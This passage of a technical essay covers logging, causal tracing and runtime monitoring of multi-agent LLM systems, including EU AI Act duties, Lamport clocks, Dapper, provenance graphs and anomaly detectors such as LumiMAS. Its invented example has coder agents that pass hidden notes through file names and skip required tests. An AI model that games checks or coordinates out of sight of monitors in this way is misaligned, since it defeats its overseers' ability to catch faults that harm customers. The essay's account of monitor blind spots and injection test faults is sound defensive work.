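The European Union's AI Act makes some recording compulsory, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The Act puts duties on both the provider, which develops or commissions the system and puts its own name on it, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who has to act | What the Act requires | For how long |
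|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, when designing the system | The system must be able to record events automatically | Over the system's lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26 | The deployer | Monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise |

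*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) summarises Articles 12 and 26 as requiring providers to design systems that keep logs and deployers to retain those logs. So for high-risk systems, the EU has largely accepted that developers must build recording in.

The EU has postponed these duties, though, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law was signed on 8 July and came into force on 27 July. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products. Mahale notes that the change applies to the whole part of the Act containing these three articles.

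Two related provisions were not postponed. Since 2 August 2026, people affected by certain high-risk decisions have had a right to an explanation from the deployer, and providers have had to investigate the causes of serious incidents. For about sixteen months, a provider may therefore have to find the cause of an incident even though the Act does not yet require anyone to keep logs. This gap is a good illustration of the argument for designed-in recording.

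The invoicing company probably has no logging duty under these articles. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) doesn't class ordinary coding agents or invoice processing as high-risk in its table of common uses. The answer would change if the company's agents began to assess customers' creditworthiness.

Other governments expect logs too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a Chinese framework under which operators of large-model services keep logs of system and user activity. It adds that an audit trail for agents has to reconstruct a chain of decisions and actions, including work that one agent hands to another.

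### Whether compliant logs would show the coders' notes

If the invoicing group did count as high-risk, Article 12 would require logs that help identify risks and support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where the log must include the time of each use and the data that led to a match. Mahale finds no minimum for credit scoring or the other Annex III uses.

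He also searched the Act's provisions on high-risk documentation and record-keeping for the words "agent", "multi-agent" and "orchestration", and found none of them. The closest provision requires providers to analyse, where relevant, how their system interacts with other AI systems. The Act treats a group of agents sold as one product as a single AI system, so this requirement would not cover interactions between the agents inside it. The provider might satisfy Article 12 by logging each request, its result and any errors, without recording what the coders sent each other.

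If the coders came from two vendors, each vendor would only have to keep the logs under its own control, and neither would need to keep the history of the shared folder. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the same problem for agents generally, where the evidence for a decision is spread over several logs and no single log captures all of it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that the duty of human oversight in Article 14 of the Act is a better basis for demanding more. A bare log may satisfy the recording duty but be useless to the person responsible for overseeing the system.

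A regulator might read Article 12 more strictly and decide that, for a group of agents, the required traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" is impossible without a record of their interactions. No regulator has tested this reading yet, because the duty doesn't apply until December 2027. A European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, could also fill in the detail. Its public enquiry ran until 20 August 2026, but the draft isn't public. Mahale found that the Commission, in requesting the standard, asked only that it cover the elements of Article 12, so neither the request nor the law supplies that detail.

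*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* suggests recording more specific fields: each transfer of authority, the system's intended and actual roles, and who owned the final decision. The proposal concerns people working with AI, but the same fields would be useful when one agent hands work to another. They wouldn't cover the notes, because the first coder never formally handed anything to the second.

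For now, the Act does not clearly require the provider to record the coders' interaction, though a log that meets its requirements could include it.

### The case for retrofitting

The obvious objection is that people running existing systems need to diagnose faults now. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% reported a mature way of governing them. Many of those companies will buy agents whose software they can't change. Even if the invoicing company should have designed better records last year, it has to find this week's fault with the records it has.

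Some agents also have no central operator who could be required to design in recording. Chan, Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that people can download models and run agents on their own machines, partly to avoid detection. *Right to History* (2026) objects that Article 12 tacitly assumes a central provider, and proposes that people be able to keep tamper-evident records of the agents on their own hardware. That would suit a careful owner, but an owner with something to hide could choose not to install the recording system.

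It may be possible to retrofit identifiers to some extent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an agent to its owner without registering every agent in advance. An investigator exposes the agent to distinctive text, called a canary, and the vendor then searches its agents' traffic for that text. The method detected simple canaries almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade it. But it works only if the vendor can search that traffic, so someone must be keeping the right records before the investigator plants the canary.

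A more serious objection is that designers record only what they foresee, just as developers wrap only the interactions they expect. A sensible designer of the invoicing group would have added fields for the planner's instructions, the test results and the reviewer's decisions, but probably not one for advice hidden in file names.

This objection is strong against recording specific fields, but weaker against broad recording. A designer could save every file name with the identity of the agent that wrote it, and every folder listing with the agent that received it, without foreseeing the notes. The designer would only need to foresee that agents sharing a folder might influence each other through it, which someone could have guessed even though nobody instructed the coders to leave notes. The designer would still miss a channel outside the folder, such as one coder inferring something from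 how busy the other keeps the test server.

A recorder designed in before deployment can capture the first incident if it covers the right channel, while a retrofitted one misses that incident and may capture the second. Designers often learn what to record in one system by retrofitting another. Once the company has seen notes in file names, for example, it can design its next group of agents so that file names are recorded from the start.

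### Cost and privacy

Storing the text is fairly cheap. The invented request in the span tree used 19,300 tokens, or about 77 kilobytes at four characters per token. A thousand such requests a day would add up to about 14 gigabytes in six months, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Kernel events could take much more space. But most of the cost is likely to be the time engineers spend building the recording system, protecting the records and reading them. Chan, Ezell and colleagues expect more detailed logs to cost the deployer more and to require more expertise to analyse, though they give no figures.

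Privacy is the harder problem. If agents take over a person's correspondence, shopping and office work, a complete record of what the agents do would cover nearly everything about the person. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn that governments or the companies running the agents could abuse such records for surveillance, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because much of their activity passes through a few companies.

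Customers also pay for less logging. In 2024 some model providers already offered businesses services that kept no logs of inputs or outputs. Google's version kept them for 72 hours, less than half the time the coders took to establish their habit. OpenTelemetry leaves prompts out of agents' records by default, which reflects the same concern about keeping detailed logs.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest collecting more information about riskier agents than about others. They would also show most people only summary figures, and require investigators to have a good reason, and perhaps an independent adjudicator's approval, to see records that identify a user.

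These limits are sensible, but they conflict with the best answer to the foresight objection, which was to record broadly. The invoicing company could keep file names, agent identities and times for six months, and delete full prompts and file contents after a few days. That would preserve the coders' notes, which happen to be in the file names. If the coders had put their advice inside the files instead, the company would have deleted it before the customers complained.

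## Whether events from different agents can be joined into one causal account

Suppose the invoicing company did keep its file names, agent identities and times. Its records show that the first coder saved the note at 10:00 and the second listed the folder at 11:00. To show that the note led the second coder to skip the slow tests, an investigator has to join at least four events: the model's reply naming the file, the save, the listing, and the second coder's choice of tests. The records don't yet link the two agents.

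Engineers disagree about how to get those links. Some pass an identifier along with each request, so that every record shows which event led to it. Others infer the links afterwards from the times and contents of the records, as AgentSight does when it matches a model's replies to system calls. After the attack on Hugging Face, the testing organisation METR traced messages to agents, and investigators doing such work may also have to infer the links.

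### Why sorting by time is not enough

Sorting all the records by time, the obvious way to join them, can put events in the wrong order because clocks on different computers never agree exactly. Lamport (1978) explained this problem in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. Suppose the first coder's clock is two seconds fast, so a file saved at 10:00:00 is recorded as saved at 10:00:02. The second coder's computer, whose clock is right, lists the folder at 10:00:01. In the sorted records, the listing comes before the save, even though it contains the new file's name.

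Lamport gives one part in a million as the typical drift of a crystal clock, which is less than a tenth of a second a day. Regular synchronisation is enough to order a save and a listing an hour apart, but it may not be enough for two coders working in parallel, whose actions may be 50 milliseconds apart.

Lamport therefore defined an order that doesn't depend on clocks. Event a happened before event b if at least one of these conditions holds:

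1. Both events belong to the same process, and a came first.
2. Event a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
3. Event a happened before some third event, which happened before b.

If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent, and neither can have affected the other.

Programs can track this order with counters. Each process raises its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message it sends. The recipient then moves its own counter past that value. If a happened before b, a always has the lower number. But concurrent events can also have different numbers, so an investigator can't infer a cause from the numbers alone.

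The counters also fail when information travels outside the system. In Lamport's example, someone enters a request on one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The second request may get the lower number because neither computer has a record of the call. Lamport notes that no method based only on events inside the system can guarantee the right order.

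If the company records only messages between agents, it misses information that passes through the file store, like the telephone call in Lamport's example. The first coder's save might be numbered 40 and the second coder's listing 12, even though the listing came an hour later. The company can fix this by treating the store as another process, which receives the save and later answers the listing. Under Lamport's conditions, the save then happened before the listing.

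But the save also happened before everything the second coder did for the rest of the day, and before the later work of every other agent that listed the folder. Lamport's relation only means that one event could have affected another, so it is more useful for ruling causes out. For example, if the second coder began skipping the slow tests before it first listed the folder, the note didn't start the habit.

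### Passing identifiers along, as Dapper does

A single search on Google can involve thousands of machines. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010), in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, describe how Google's engineers follow a request through all of them. Dapper works in four steps:

1. When a request arrives, Dapper gives it a random trace identifier and opens a first span.
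2. It keeps the trace and span identifiers with the thread, the strand of the program that is handling the request.
3. If the program puts off some of the work until later, Dapper stores the identifiers with that work and restores them when it starts.
4. If the program calls another server, the identifiers travel with the call, and the other server opens a span that names the caller's span as its parent.

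An engineer can then rebuild the tree by matching identifiers instead of guessing from timestamps. The tree also helps when clocks disagree. A server can't receive a request before the caller sends it, or reply after the caller has the answer, so the caller's timestamps limit when the server's events could have happened.

Dapper worked well at Google because nearly all of Google's programs used the same few libraries. Engineers added the central code to those libraries, in fewer than 1,000 lines of C++ and 800 of Java. Only 73 of the thousands of programs needed manual help to pass the identifiers correctly, and a few others used communication methods that Dapper didn't cover. A company that buys agents from several vendors has no common library to change, so it should expect many more gaps.

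Dapper also has trouble with work that has several causes. Programs sometimes collect a few requests and write them to disk together. Each span belongs to only one trace, so only one request appears responsible for the write. Agents' work normally has several causes. If the planner reads reports from the two coders and the reviewer and then writes a new plan, that plan has three causes in the records, but a single parent field can hold only one.

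Sampling can remove links too. When Google recorded every search request, the average response time rose by 16.3%, so the first version of Dapper kept about one trace in 1,024. Sigelman and colleagues found this was enough for busy services, where an important pattern occurs thousands of times. But if two coders work on separate requests and the company samples each independently at that rate, it will keep both traces in only about one case in a million. Sigelman and colleagues say that quieter services can handle the load of tracing everything. A company with four agents should do so.

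### How a shared file breaks the trail

An identifier is kept only as long as each program passes it to the next. The planner's request can carry one to the first coder, and the coder's save can carry it to the file store. The store then writes the file and replies, which ends the request. Unless the store saves the identifier with the file, the identifier goes no further. When the second coder lists the folder an hour later, it is working on another request with a different trace identifier, and neither trace refers to the other, even if both are complete.

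To fix this, the file store can save the first coder's trace and span identifiers with the file and return them with the listing. OpenTelemetry can record the connection as a span link, which can join spans from separate traces. *Spanergy* (2026), which measures the energy that requests use, follows such links from the program that consumes a message back to the one that produced it, but only where the message carries the producer's span identifier. Lamport also suggested passing an identifier along in the telephone call, where the caller could read out the number of the first request and the friend could ask for a higher one.

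The same repair would suit a shared memory, where agents store notes for later use. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how researchers trace the evidence behind agents' actions, says memory tracing is underdeveloped. It recommends labelling each item with its source, when it was written, any updates, and where agents later used it. *MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a shared memory that records how its contents came about and uses this history to decide what an agent may retrieve and act on.

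Stored identifiers, like labels on a folder, don't show which item mattered. If the folder holds 300 files, the second coder's span gets up to 300 links, and the investigator still has to find the note.

Identifiers also can't cover actions that the agents' software misses or misreports. *ExecWeave* (2026) points out that a recorder in the operating system can detect the effect of such an action without any identifier. An investigator then has to infer where that effect belongs in the trace.

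### Inferring paths from message times

In *Performance Debugging for Distributed Systems of Black Boxes*, Aguilera, Mogul and colleagues (2003) tried to diagnose slow systems without identifiers that follow a request through the whole system. Companies were buying systems made of programs from competing vendors, usually without the source code, and needed to find out which program was slowing the system down. Aguilera and colleagues used records of the messages between programs, mainly the time, sender and receiver of each. They assumed that nearly all delay arises inside the programs, not on the network, and looked for paths that messages repeatedly took through the system.

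The nesting algorithm is for programs that call each other and wait for a reply. It needs records that show whether each message is a call or a reply, and it works much better if they also identify which call a reply belongs to. If A calls B, and B calls C before replying to A, the call to C lies inside the call to B. The algorithm pairs each call with its reply and lists every earlier call that could have caused that call.

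Often a call has several candidate parents. Suppose A calls B at 0 and 3 seconds, B calls C at 5 and 8 seconds, and both of A's calls stay open until after C has replied. Either call from A could have caused each call to C, so the possible delays are 5 or 2 seconds for the first call to C and 8 or 5 seconds for the second. The algorithm divides one point equally among the candidates for each call. The 5-second delay gets one point in total and the other delays get half a point each, so the algorithm pairs 0 with 5 and 3 with 8. Over a long record, a real delay gets many points and accidental ones get few. The algorithm also lowers a candidate's score if it already has similar calls assigned to it, then joins the chosen pairs into paths.

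This method fails if a program replies before it does the work. For example, if an agent answers "accepted" and then starts the task, its later calls are no longer nested inside the original one.

The convolution algorithm doesn't need replies, and uses only the time, sender and receiver of each message. It counts the messages in each short interval and tests whether B tends to send messages to C a fixed time after it receives messages from A:

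M(d) = Σₜ x(t) · y(t + d)

Here x(t) is the number of messages from A to B in interval t, y(t) is the number from B to C, and d is the delay under test. Aguilera and colleagues use the square roots of these counts so that busy intervals don't dominate. If B usually takes d seconds, M(d) has a spike. The algorithm accepts a spike only if it stands well above the average, for example by four standard deviations, and then repeats the search from C to extend the path.

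### A worked example

Suppose B receives messages from two agents, A and D, and sends messages to C.

| Messages | Times in seconds |
|---|---|
| A to B | 0, 10, 20 |
| D to B | 3, 11, 27 |
| B to C | 4, 14, 24 |

Subtracting each arrival at B from each later message to C gives every possible delay.

| Possible delay | Matches for A | Matches for D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 3 | 0 |
| 14 s | 2 | 0 |
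| 24 s | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 11, 13 and 21 s | 0 | 1 each |

Each of B's three messages comes 4 seconds after a message from A, and no other agent has a constant delay that fits all three. The delays between D's messages and B's never repeat, and D's last message arrives after B has finished. The natural conclusion is that B writes to C 4 seconds after hearing from A.

Three messages are too few to be sure that B is responding to A. Because A writes exactly every ten seconds, a 14-second delay also matches twice. If B ran on its own ten-second timer and ignored A, the records would look the same. Irregular messages would be better evidence, because an unrelated timer couldn't match their timing.

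### How well the algorithms worked

Aguilera and colleagues tested the algorithms mostly on records whose true paths they already knew. They removed the identifying information and checked whether the algorithms could recover the paths.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulated web service, about 200,000 messages, with 200 ms added at one server | The nesting algorithm found a rise from 97 to 281 ms at the right place, and the convolution algorithm a rise from 10 to 210 ms |
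| Demonstration shop, with 50 ms added in one component | The nesting algorithm found a rise from 3 to 68 ms in that component |
| Two months of one researcher's email, with 81,044 records of servers passing messages on | The convolution algorithm found every frequent path, but 21% to 29% of its results were false |

In the email test, Aguilera and colleagues eliminated the false paths at all but the coarsest time setting by ignoring paths with fewer than 100 messages. Losing less than 1% of messages did not affect the nesting algorithm's results, which remained usable up to a loss of about 10%.

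These are good results for finding slow servers, but the tests didn't include a heavily used commercial system. Aguilera and colleagues also say they didn't aim to diagnose the causes of faulty behaviour. *WAP5*, by Reynolds, Wiener and colleagues, later extended the basic approach to programs spread over long distances, and *E2EProf* describes a version fast enough to use while a system is running.

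### When an agent takes between 2 and 60 seconds

A web server usually takes about the same time to handle similar requests, but a language-model agent may answer one message in two seconds and spend a minute on the next, depending on how much it writes and how many tools it calls.

In the example, suppose B still responds only to A, but takes 37, 5 and 52 seconds to respond to the three messages. C now gets messages at 15, 37 and 72 seconds. When we repeat the subtraction, no delay occurs twice for either A or D, so the timing no longer favours A.

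More messages help only to some extent. Suppose A sends B 100 messages at random times over 1,000 seconds, and B sends C one message for each. If delays are grouped into one-second intervals, unrelated messages would produce about 10 matches at any given delay, with a standard deviation of about 3.

| B's delay | Matches expected at a true delay | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4 seconds | 110 | 10 |
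| Anywhere from 2 to 60 seconds, all equally likely | 12 | 10 |

The spike has disappeared. An engineer can recover some of the signal by counting all delays from 2 to 60 seconds together, which gives about 674 matches, roughly four standard deviations above the 580 expected by chance. That is just enough to suggest that A's messages lead to B's. But each message to C now has about six messages from A in the preceding minute, and the engineer can't tell which of them caused it. So timing may still show that two agents are connected even when it can no longer show which event led to which.

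The coders' notes are an even harder case. Aguilera and colleagues say that the convolution algorithm cannot find rare events, especially when the delay varies a lot. The coders leave only a few notes a week, and a note may wait an hour or a weekend before the second coder lists the folder.

### Matching text and files

An investigator who can read the contents doesn't need a regular delay to link two events. If a phrase as unusual as "reviewer_never_runs_slow_tests" appears in the first coder's save and then in the second coder's prompt, that is strong evidence that the text travelled from one to the other. A name like "tests_passed" would not show this, because any coder might choose it.

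Even unusual text produces false matches if the search is large enough. Suppose an engineer compares 10,000 file names with 10,000 prompts, which makes 100 million pairs. If each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a phrase by coincidence, there will be about 100 false matches. Two copies of the same model are also likely to choose similar wording, so coincidental matches are probably more common among agents than among people. The search also misses a step if the second coder repeats the advice in its own words.

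File hashes are stricter and work well for following an exact copy from one agent to another, but changing a single letter breaks the match. Files can also match without sharing a history, for example when two agents independently create empty files or add the same standard licence. A hash of the note's contents would not include the advice, which is in the file's name.

### Provenance graphs and false links

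Security investigators have long joined records by following files and processes. They build a provenance graph, in which the points are processes, files and network connections, and the arrows are events such as a read or a write. *SPARSE* (2024), which describes a tool for investigating attacks, gives a simple rule for joining two events. Write each event as (u, v, t), for an arrow from u to v at time t. Then a later event may depend on an earlier one if

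v₁ = u₂ and t₁ < t₂

The earlier arrow ends where the later one begins. For example, if the first coder writes a file and another process later reads it, the two arrows meet at the file. An investigator can follow the arrows back from an alert to everything that might have led to it. *SherAgent* (2026) credits an early version of this method to a tool called BackTracker.

Following the arrows usually leads to far too many events. *ProGQL* (2025) attributes this to using happened-before as the test for dependence. *HADES* (2024) explains that an investigator has to treat every input to a long-running process as a possible cause of every later output. If a coder's process reads 200 files and writes 50 in a day, with the reads and writes evenly interspersed, the graph contains about 5,000 possible links between them. Labels on a shared folder would cause the same dependency explosion.

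This problem is worse with agents, because a model normally receives the earlier part of the conversation again with each new request. A file name that the second coder read in the morning may still be in the prompt in the afternoon, along with everything it has read since. The graph can't show which of those items influenced the reply.

Some tools add uncertain links to avoid missing real ones. When a process started by an agent ends, Agent-Warden links it back to its parent, even if no data passed between them. Cui and colleagues do this because an agent may use a short-lived helper process, and they make clear that the link doesn't prove data flowed.

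Other tools remove weak links, which can be risky for groups of agents. *HOLMES* (2018), which describes an attack-detection system, gives the example of an unrelated process that reads a log file connected with an attack. The graph links that process to the attacker, even though it was started separately. HOLMES therefore gives more weight to paths whose processes all descend from a common ancestor. This makes sense for an intruder, whose programs tend to start one another. But if the company starts its two coders as separate programs, HOLMES would give less weight to the path through the shared folder.

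Looking for unusual events has a similar weakness. The 2020 survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* describes an attack that ran entirely through the ordinary steps of Git, a tool for managing code, so its events didn't stand out. The coders' saves and listings are just as ordinary. The survey concludes that only more detailed records can fundamentally solve dependency explosion, and that the other methods merely reduce it. For the coders, that might mean recording which file names were in the prompt for each decision. This would shorten the list of candidates but wouldn't show which one the model acted on.

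### What missing links do to a chain

False links give an investigator too many paths to follow. When links are missing, there may be no path to follow, and *SherAgent* notes that methods which follow connections in a graph stall when a process, file or relationship is absent.

Suppose a harmful habit passes through ten links on its way from one agent's first note to a customer's invoice. If the records contain each link with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all ten survive is

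0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So a recorder that catches nine links out of ten preserves the whole chain only 35% of the time.

| Chance of recording each link | 5 links | 10 links | 20 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 12% |

An investigator working backwards from the invoice would get through about six of the ten links on average before reaching a gap or the beginning. Adding a 10% chance of following a false link at each step would do as much damage as the gaps, reducing the chance of reconstructing the chain correctly from 35% to 12%.

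The nesting algorithm could tolerate lost messages because it had thousands of examples of the same path, and a complete example could make up for one with a gap. An investigator who wants to know how one particular error reached a customer has only one example, so this tolerance is little help.

Gaps in real logs are rarely independent. If the company forgot to log the file store, it loses every link that runs through a file, while links through direct messages may all survive. With 90% of links recorded on average, some chains could be complete while others are impossible to reconstruct. The company should therefore check which kinds of link it misses, because the overall percentage is a poor guide to any particular chain.

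Recording each link in two ways can make it much more likely that the whole chain is captured. If a wrapper inside the agents and a recorder outside them each capture 90% of links, and their misses are independent, together they capture 99% of links, and they capture every link in a ten-link chain about 90% of the time. But this calculation doesn't apply to a link that both are certain to miss. For the coders, that is the link between reading the note and deciding to skip the tests, which happens inside the model.

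## Whether collective behaviour can be detected while it is happening

An investigator can spend days joining old records into a chain, but a runtime monitor has to judge each record as it arrives, usually before the rest of the chain exists. If the invoicing company had noticed on the first day that the second coder was skipping the slow tests, the rounding error would probably not have reached customers. To catch such behaviour early, engineers can write a rule and check every event against it, or train or instruct a program to recognise runs that look wrong.

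### Checking events against a written rule

Runtime verification means checking a running system against a written rule. Engineers state the rule precisely, often in a temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Software then turns the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that is in one state at a time and may change state when an event arrives. As Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, this requires no model of how the system works, so it suits agents whose vendors don't release their code, provided the relevant events are visible.

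Suppose a coder may submit code only if the full tests have finished since its last edit. A separate automaton follows each task.

| Current state | Coder edits the code | Full tests finish | Coder submits the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | Untested | Tested | Violated |
| Tested | Untested | Tested | Satisfied |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

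*Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) defines the three possible verdicts. A monitor returns "true" if every possible continuation of the record satisfies the rule, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "undecided" otherwise. While a task is untested or tested, the verdict is undecided because the coder could still satisfy or violate the rule. A verdict of true or false never changes (*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, 2019). When the second coder submits its code after running only the quick tests, the automaton moves from untested to violated, and the company can hold the code back.

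Such checks take very little time. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports checking times in the range of microseconds, excluding model and network time. It also compares its monitor with MonPoly, an independent checking program, on 18 records of simulated medical evacuations. Both found violations at the same six points and nowhere else.

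### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

The planner's work depends on replies, so the company might add the rule "every delegated task is eventually answered". No monitor can ever decide whether this rule holds. Suppose the planner delegates a task at 10:00 and has no answer by noon. An answer at 12:01 would still satisfy the rule, so the monitor cannot return "false". Even if the coders have answered every task so far, the planner may later delegate one that nobody answers, so the monitor cannot return "true" either. Amara and colleagues make the same argument about requests and grants.

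With a deadline of ten minutes, the rule becomes

G(task → F≤10 answer)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F≤10 means "at some point within the next ten minutes". If the planner delegates a task at 10:00 and nobody answers, the verdict is undecided until 10:10 and false after that. The verdict can change without a new event, so the monitor needs a timer as well as a stream of events. Even if every task so far has been answered on time, the monitor can't return "true", because the next answer might be late.

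*Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) works through a rule of this kind and also covers events whose times are known only to a limited precision. As written, the formula counts one answer as the response to every open task, so the company needs a separate automaton for each task and a task number in each answer. The identifiers that tracing tools pass along can also serve as these task numbers.

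Someone also has to choose the deadline. Ten minutes is generous for an agent that usually answers within a minute, but a coder working through a difficult request might take twelve. The monitor would then correctly report a violation even though nothing was wrong.

There are partial remedies when no deadline makes sense. If a run has definitely ended, the company can check the finished record for tasks that nobody answered, though by then it is too late to intervene in that run. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes monitors that replace "undecided" with two verdicts, "presumably true" while nothing forbidden has happened and "presumably false" while something required is still missing. *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) shows more generally that monitors can partly check rules that they can't fully decide.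 For timed rules in one standard form, Grosen and colleagues proved that software can work out beforehand whether a conclusive verdict is possible, so engineers can avoid building a monitor that will never return one.

### Rules for exchanges between agents

Researchers applied these methods to groups of agents long before agents ran on language models. *On the Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols* (2019) describes trace expressions, a notation for allowed sequences of events that was first devised for monitoring multi-agent systems. *RV4JaCa* (2022) adds a monitor to JaCaMo, a platform for building such systems. One of its rules requires an agent to reply to a message before sending one about something else. A message log would also contain evidence of a breach, but the monitor detects the breach when it happens.

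*RV4JaCa* also describes earlier work that splits a group protocol into parts, each covering one agent's side, with a monitor for each part. This is useful when no single observer receives all the messages. *Runtime Verification of Interactions Using Automata* (2025) notes that a central observer can be too strong an assumption for a distributed system.

Monitoring is also harder when the coders work in parallel, because two unrelated saves may reach the monitor in either order, and that order shouldn't affect the verdict. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines verdicts that stay the same for every order of independent events, but the monitors for them can become extremely large.

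Work on language-model agents has mostly used simpler checks. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) puts a checking program between agents that negotiate over A2A, a messaging protocol for agents. The program tests each message against concrete rules rather than proving properties of all possible negotiations, which would take too long in a live system. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, which treats a conversation as a series of events and checks safety rules about what has happened so far.

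TemporalGuard must first translate messages into statements that are either true or false. For the planner's rule, somebody has to decide whether "I'll look at this after lunch" counts as an answer. The automaton applies the rule exactly, but its results can only be as reliable as this translation.

### When nobody has written the rule

The coders' notes would pass all these checks, because the coders are allowed to save files and list the folder, and neither sends the other a message that a protocol could forbid. An engineer would need to already know about the notes to write a rule against them.

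Rules about outcomes, such as the requirement to run the full tests, partly get around this. The company could also require coders to run the full tests on at least 45 of any 50 consecutive tasks, which would reveal a gradual decline. *SoK* points out that basic temporal logic can't conveniently express rates over a moving window, because it has no arithmetic, and recommends languages that can count and average. But outcome rules work only if someone knows which outcomes matter, and nobody would have written one for a shared convention that looked harmless when it began.

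Anomaly detection looks for runs that differ from earlier ones or from what a judge considers reasonable, so it needs no such rule. Wang and colleagues compare nine studies of this kind in their survey of agent logs. They mark only four as able to work before the record is complete, and only two of those as suitable for multi-agent systems. These two are LumiMAS and a method that has a language model judge each agent's part of the record, then combines the judgements with the context of the whole run.

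### What LumiMAS detects

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) collects two kinds of signal from a group of agents. The performance signals include running times, token counts, tool failures and repeated actions. A small model produces the semantic signals by converting each text output from an agent's model into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

An autoencoder then compresses these numbers and reconstructs them from the compressed form. Solomon and colleagues trained it on normal runs only, so it should reconstruct a normal run well and an unusual one badly. LumiMAS raises an alert when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. It uses one autoencoder for each of the two kinds of signal and a third that combines their compressed forms.

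Solomon and colleagues built or adapted seven applications, including a trip planner and a team of estate agents, and recorded more than 2,000 normal runs of each. They tested LumiMAS on 200 runs per application, half of them faulty. For comparison, they had GPT-4o judge each agent's input and output. The table gives each method's sensitivity (the share of faulty runs it caught) and false-alarm rate (the share of normal runs it flagged).

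| Fault | LumiMAS: caught | LumiMAS: false alarms | Model judge: caught | Model judge: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Malicious instructions in a user's request | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| False material in a reference database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

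The combined detector did best against malicious web pages, which sent agents into long, repetitive searches. It did worse than guessing on the poisoned database, flagging a larger share of the normal runs than of the poisoned ones. The text-only detector did much better there (71% caught, 28% false alarms), because the damage was in the wording and the performance signals added mostly noise. The judge, GPT-4o, caught bias well but missed most invented facts. It is an old model, and newer judges may do better.

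LumiMAS took 0.057 seconds on average to judge a run, while the fastest methods based on a language model took about 8.4 seconds. The simple judge used between 2,200 and 6,600 tokens, depending on the application, and LumiMAS's detector used none. But the 0.057 seconds covers only the calculation. The signals include an agent's total running time and the length of its final output, so LumiMAS doesn't have them all until the agent finishes.

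The results probably overstate somewhat how well the autoencoders would detect unforeseen faults. The autoencoders learned only from normal runs, but Solomon and colleagues set the alert threshold using examples of the faults they were testing for, which a company looking for an unknown collective behaviour would not have.

LumiMAS also judges one run at a time, so it can miss an exchange that spans two requests, as the coders' notes may. The second coder's run might still look odd, because nine seconds of testing is much less than the usual four minutes. But if the habit had already begun when the company recorded its "normal" runs, the autoencoder would learn to treat nine seconds as normal. Retraining carries the same risk. Solomon and colleagues found that the detector had to be retrained after a tool was replaced, and each retraining could teach it to treat whatever the group had started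 doing in the meantime as normal. Before retraining, an engineer should therefore compare the new training runs with some old ones.

### Warnings of wasted work

*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used much simpler signals on a group of three agents. An orchestrator chose each step, a search agent found sources, and an execution agent ran calculations. The group attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants that use tools, taking at most eight steps on each.

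Their monitor raised a warning when the orchestrator repeated an action or alternated between two, when several steps produced no new sources or facts, when tools kept failing, or when the group was using up its token budget without learning much. It could check for all of these during the run without calling another model. In one run, the orchestrator searched twice for the indentation of an Audre Lorde poem and then kept reopening the same web pages. Every search succeeded, so a monitor that looked only for errors would not have raised a warning.

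The group produced a usable answer in 98 runs and failed in 67. The monitor raised a warning in 56 of the failed runs (84%) and in 27 of the successful runs (28%), the latter calculated from the totals for each difficulty level. In the failed runs with a warning, the agents used an average of 58% of their tokens after the first warning, so there was often time to intervene.

"Usable" here means only that the orchestrator accepted its own answer. Li and colleagues had a model check 30 usable answers against the correct ones, and it marked only 12 as right. The warnings are therefore evidence that a group is stuck, but not that its answer is wrong.

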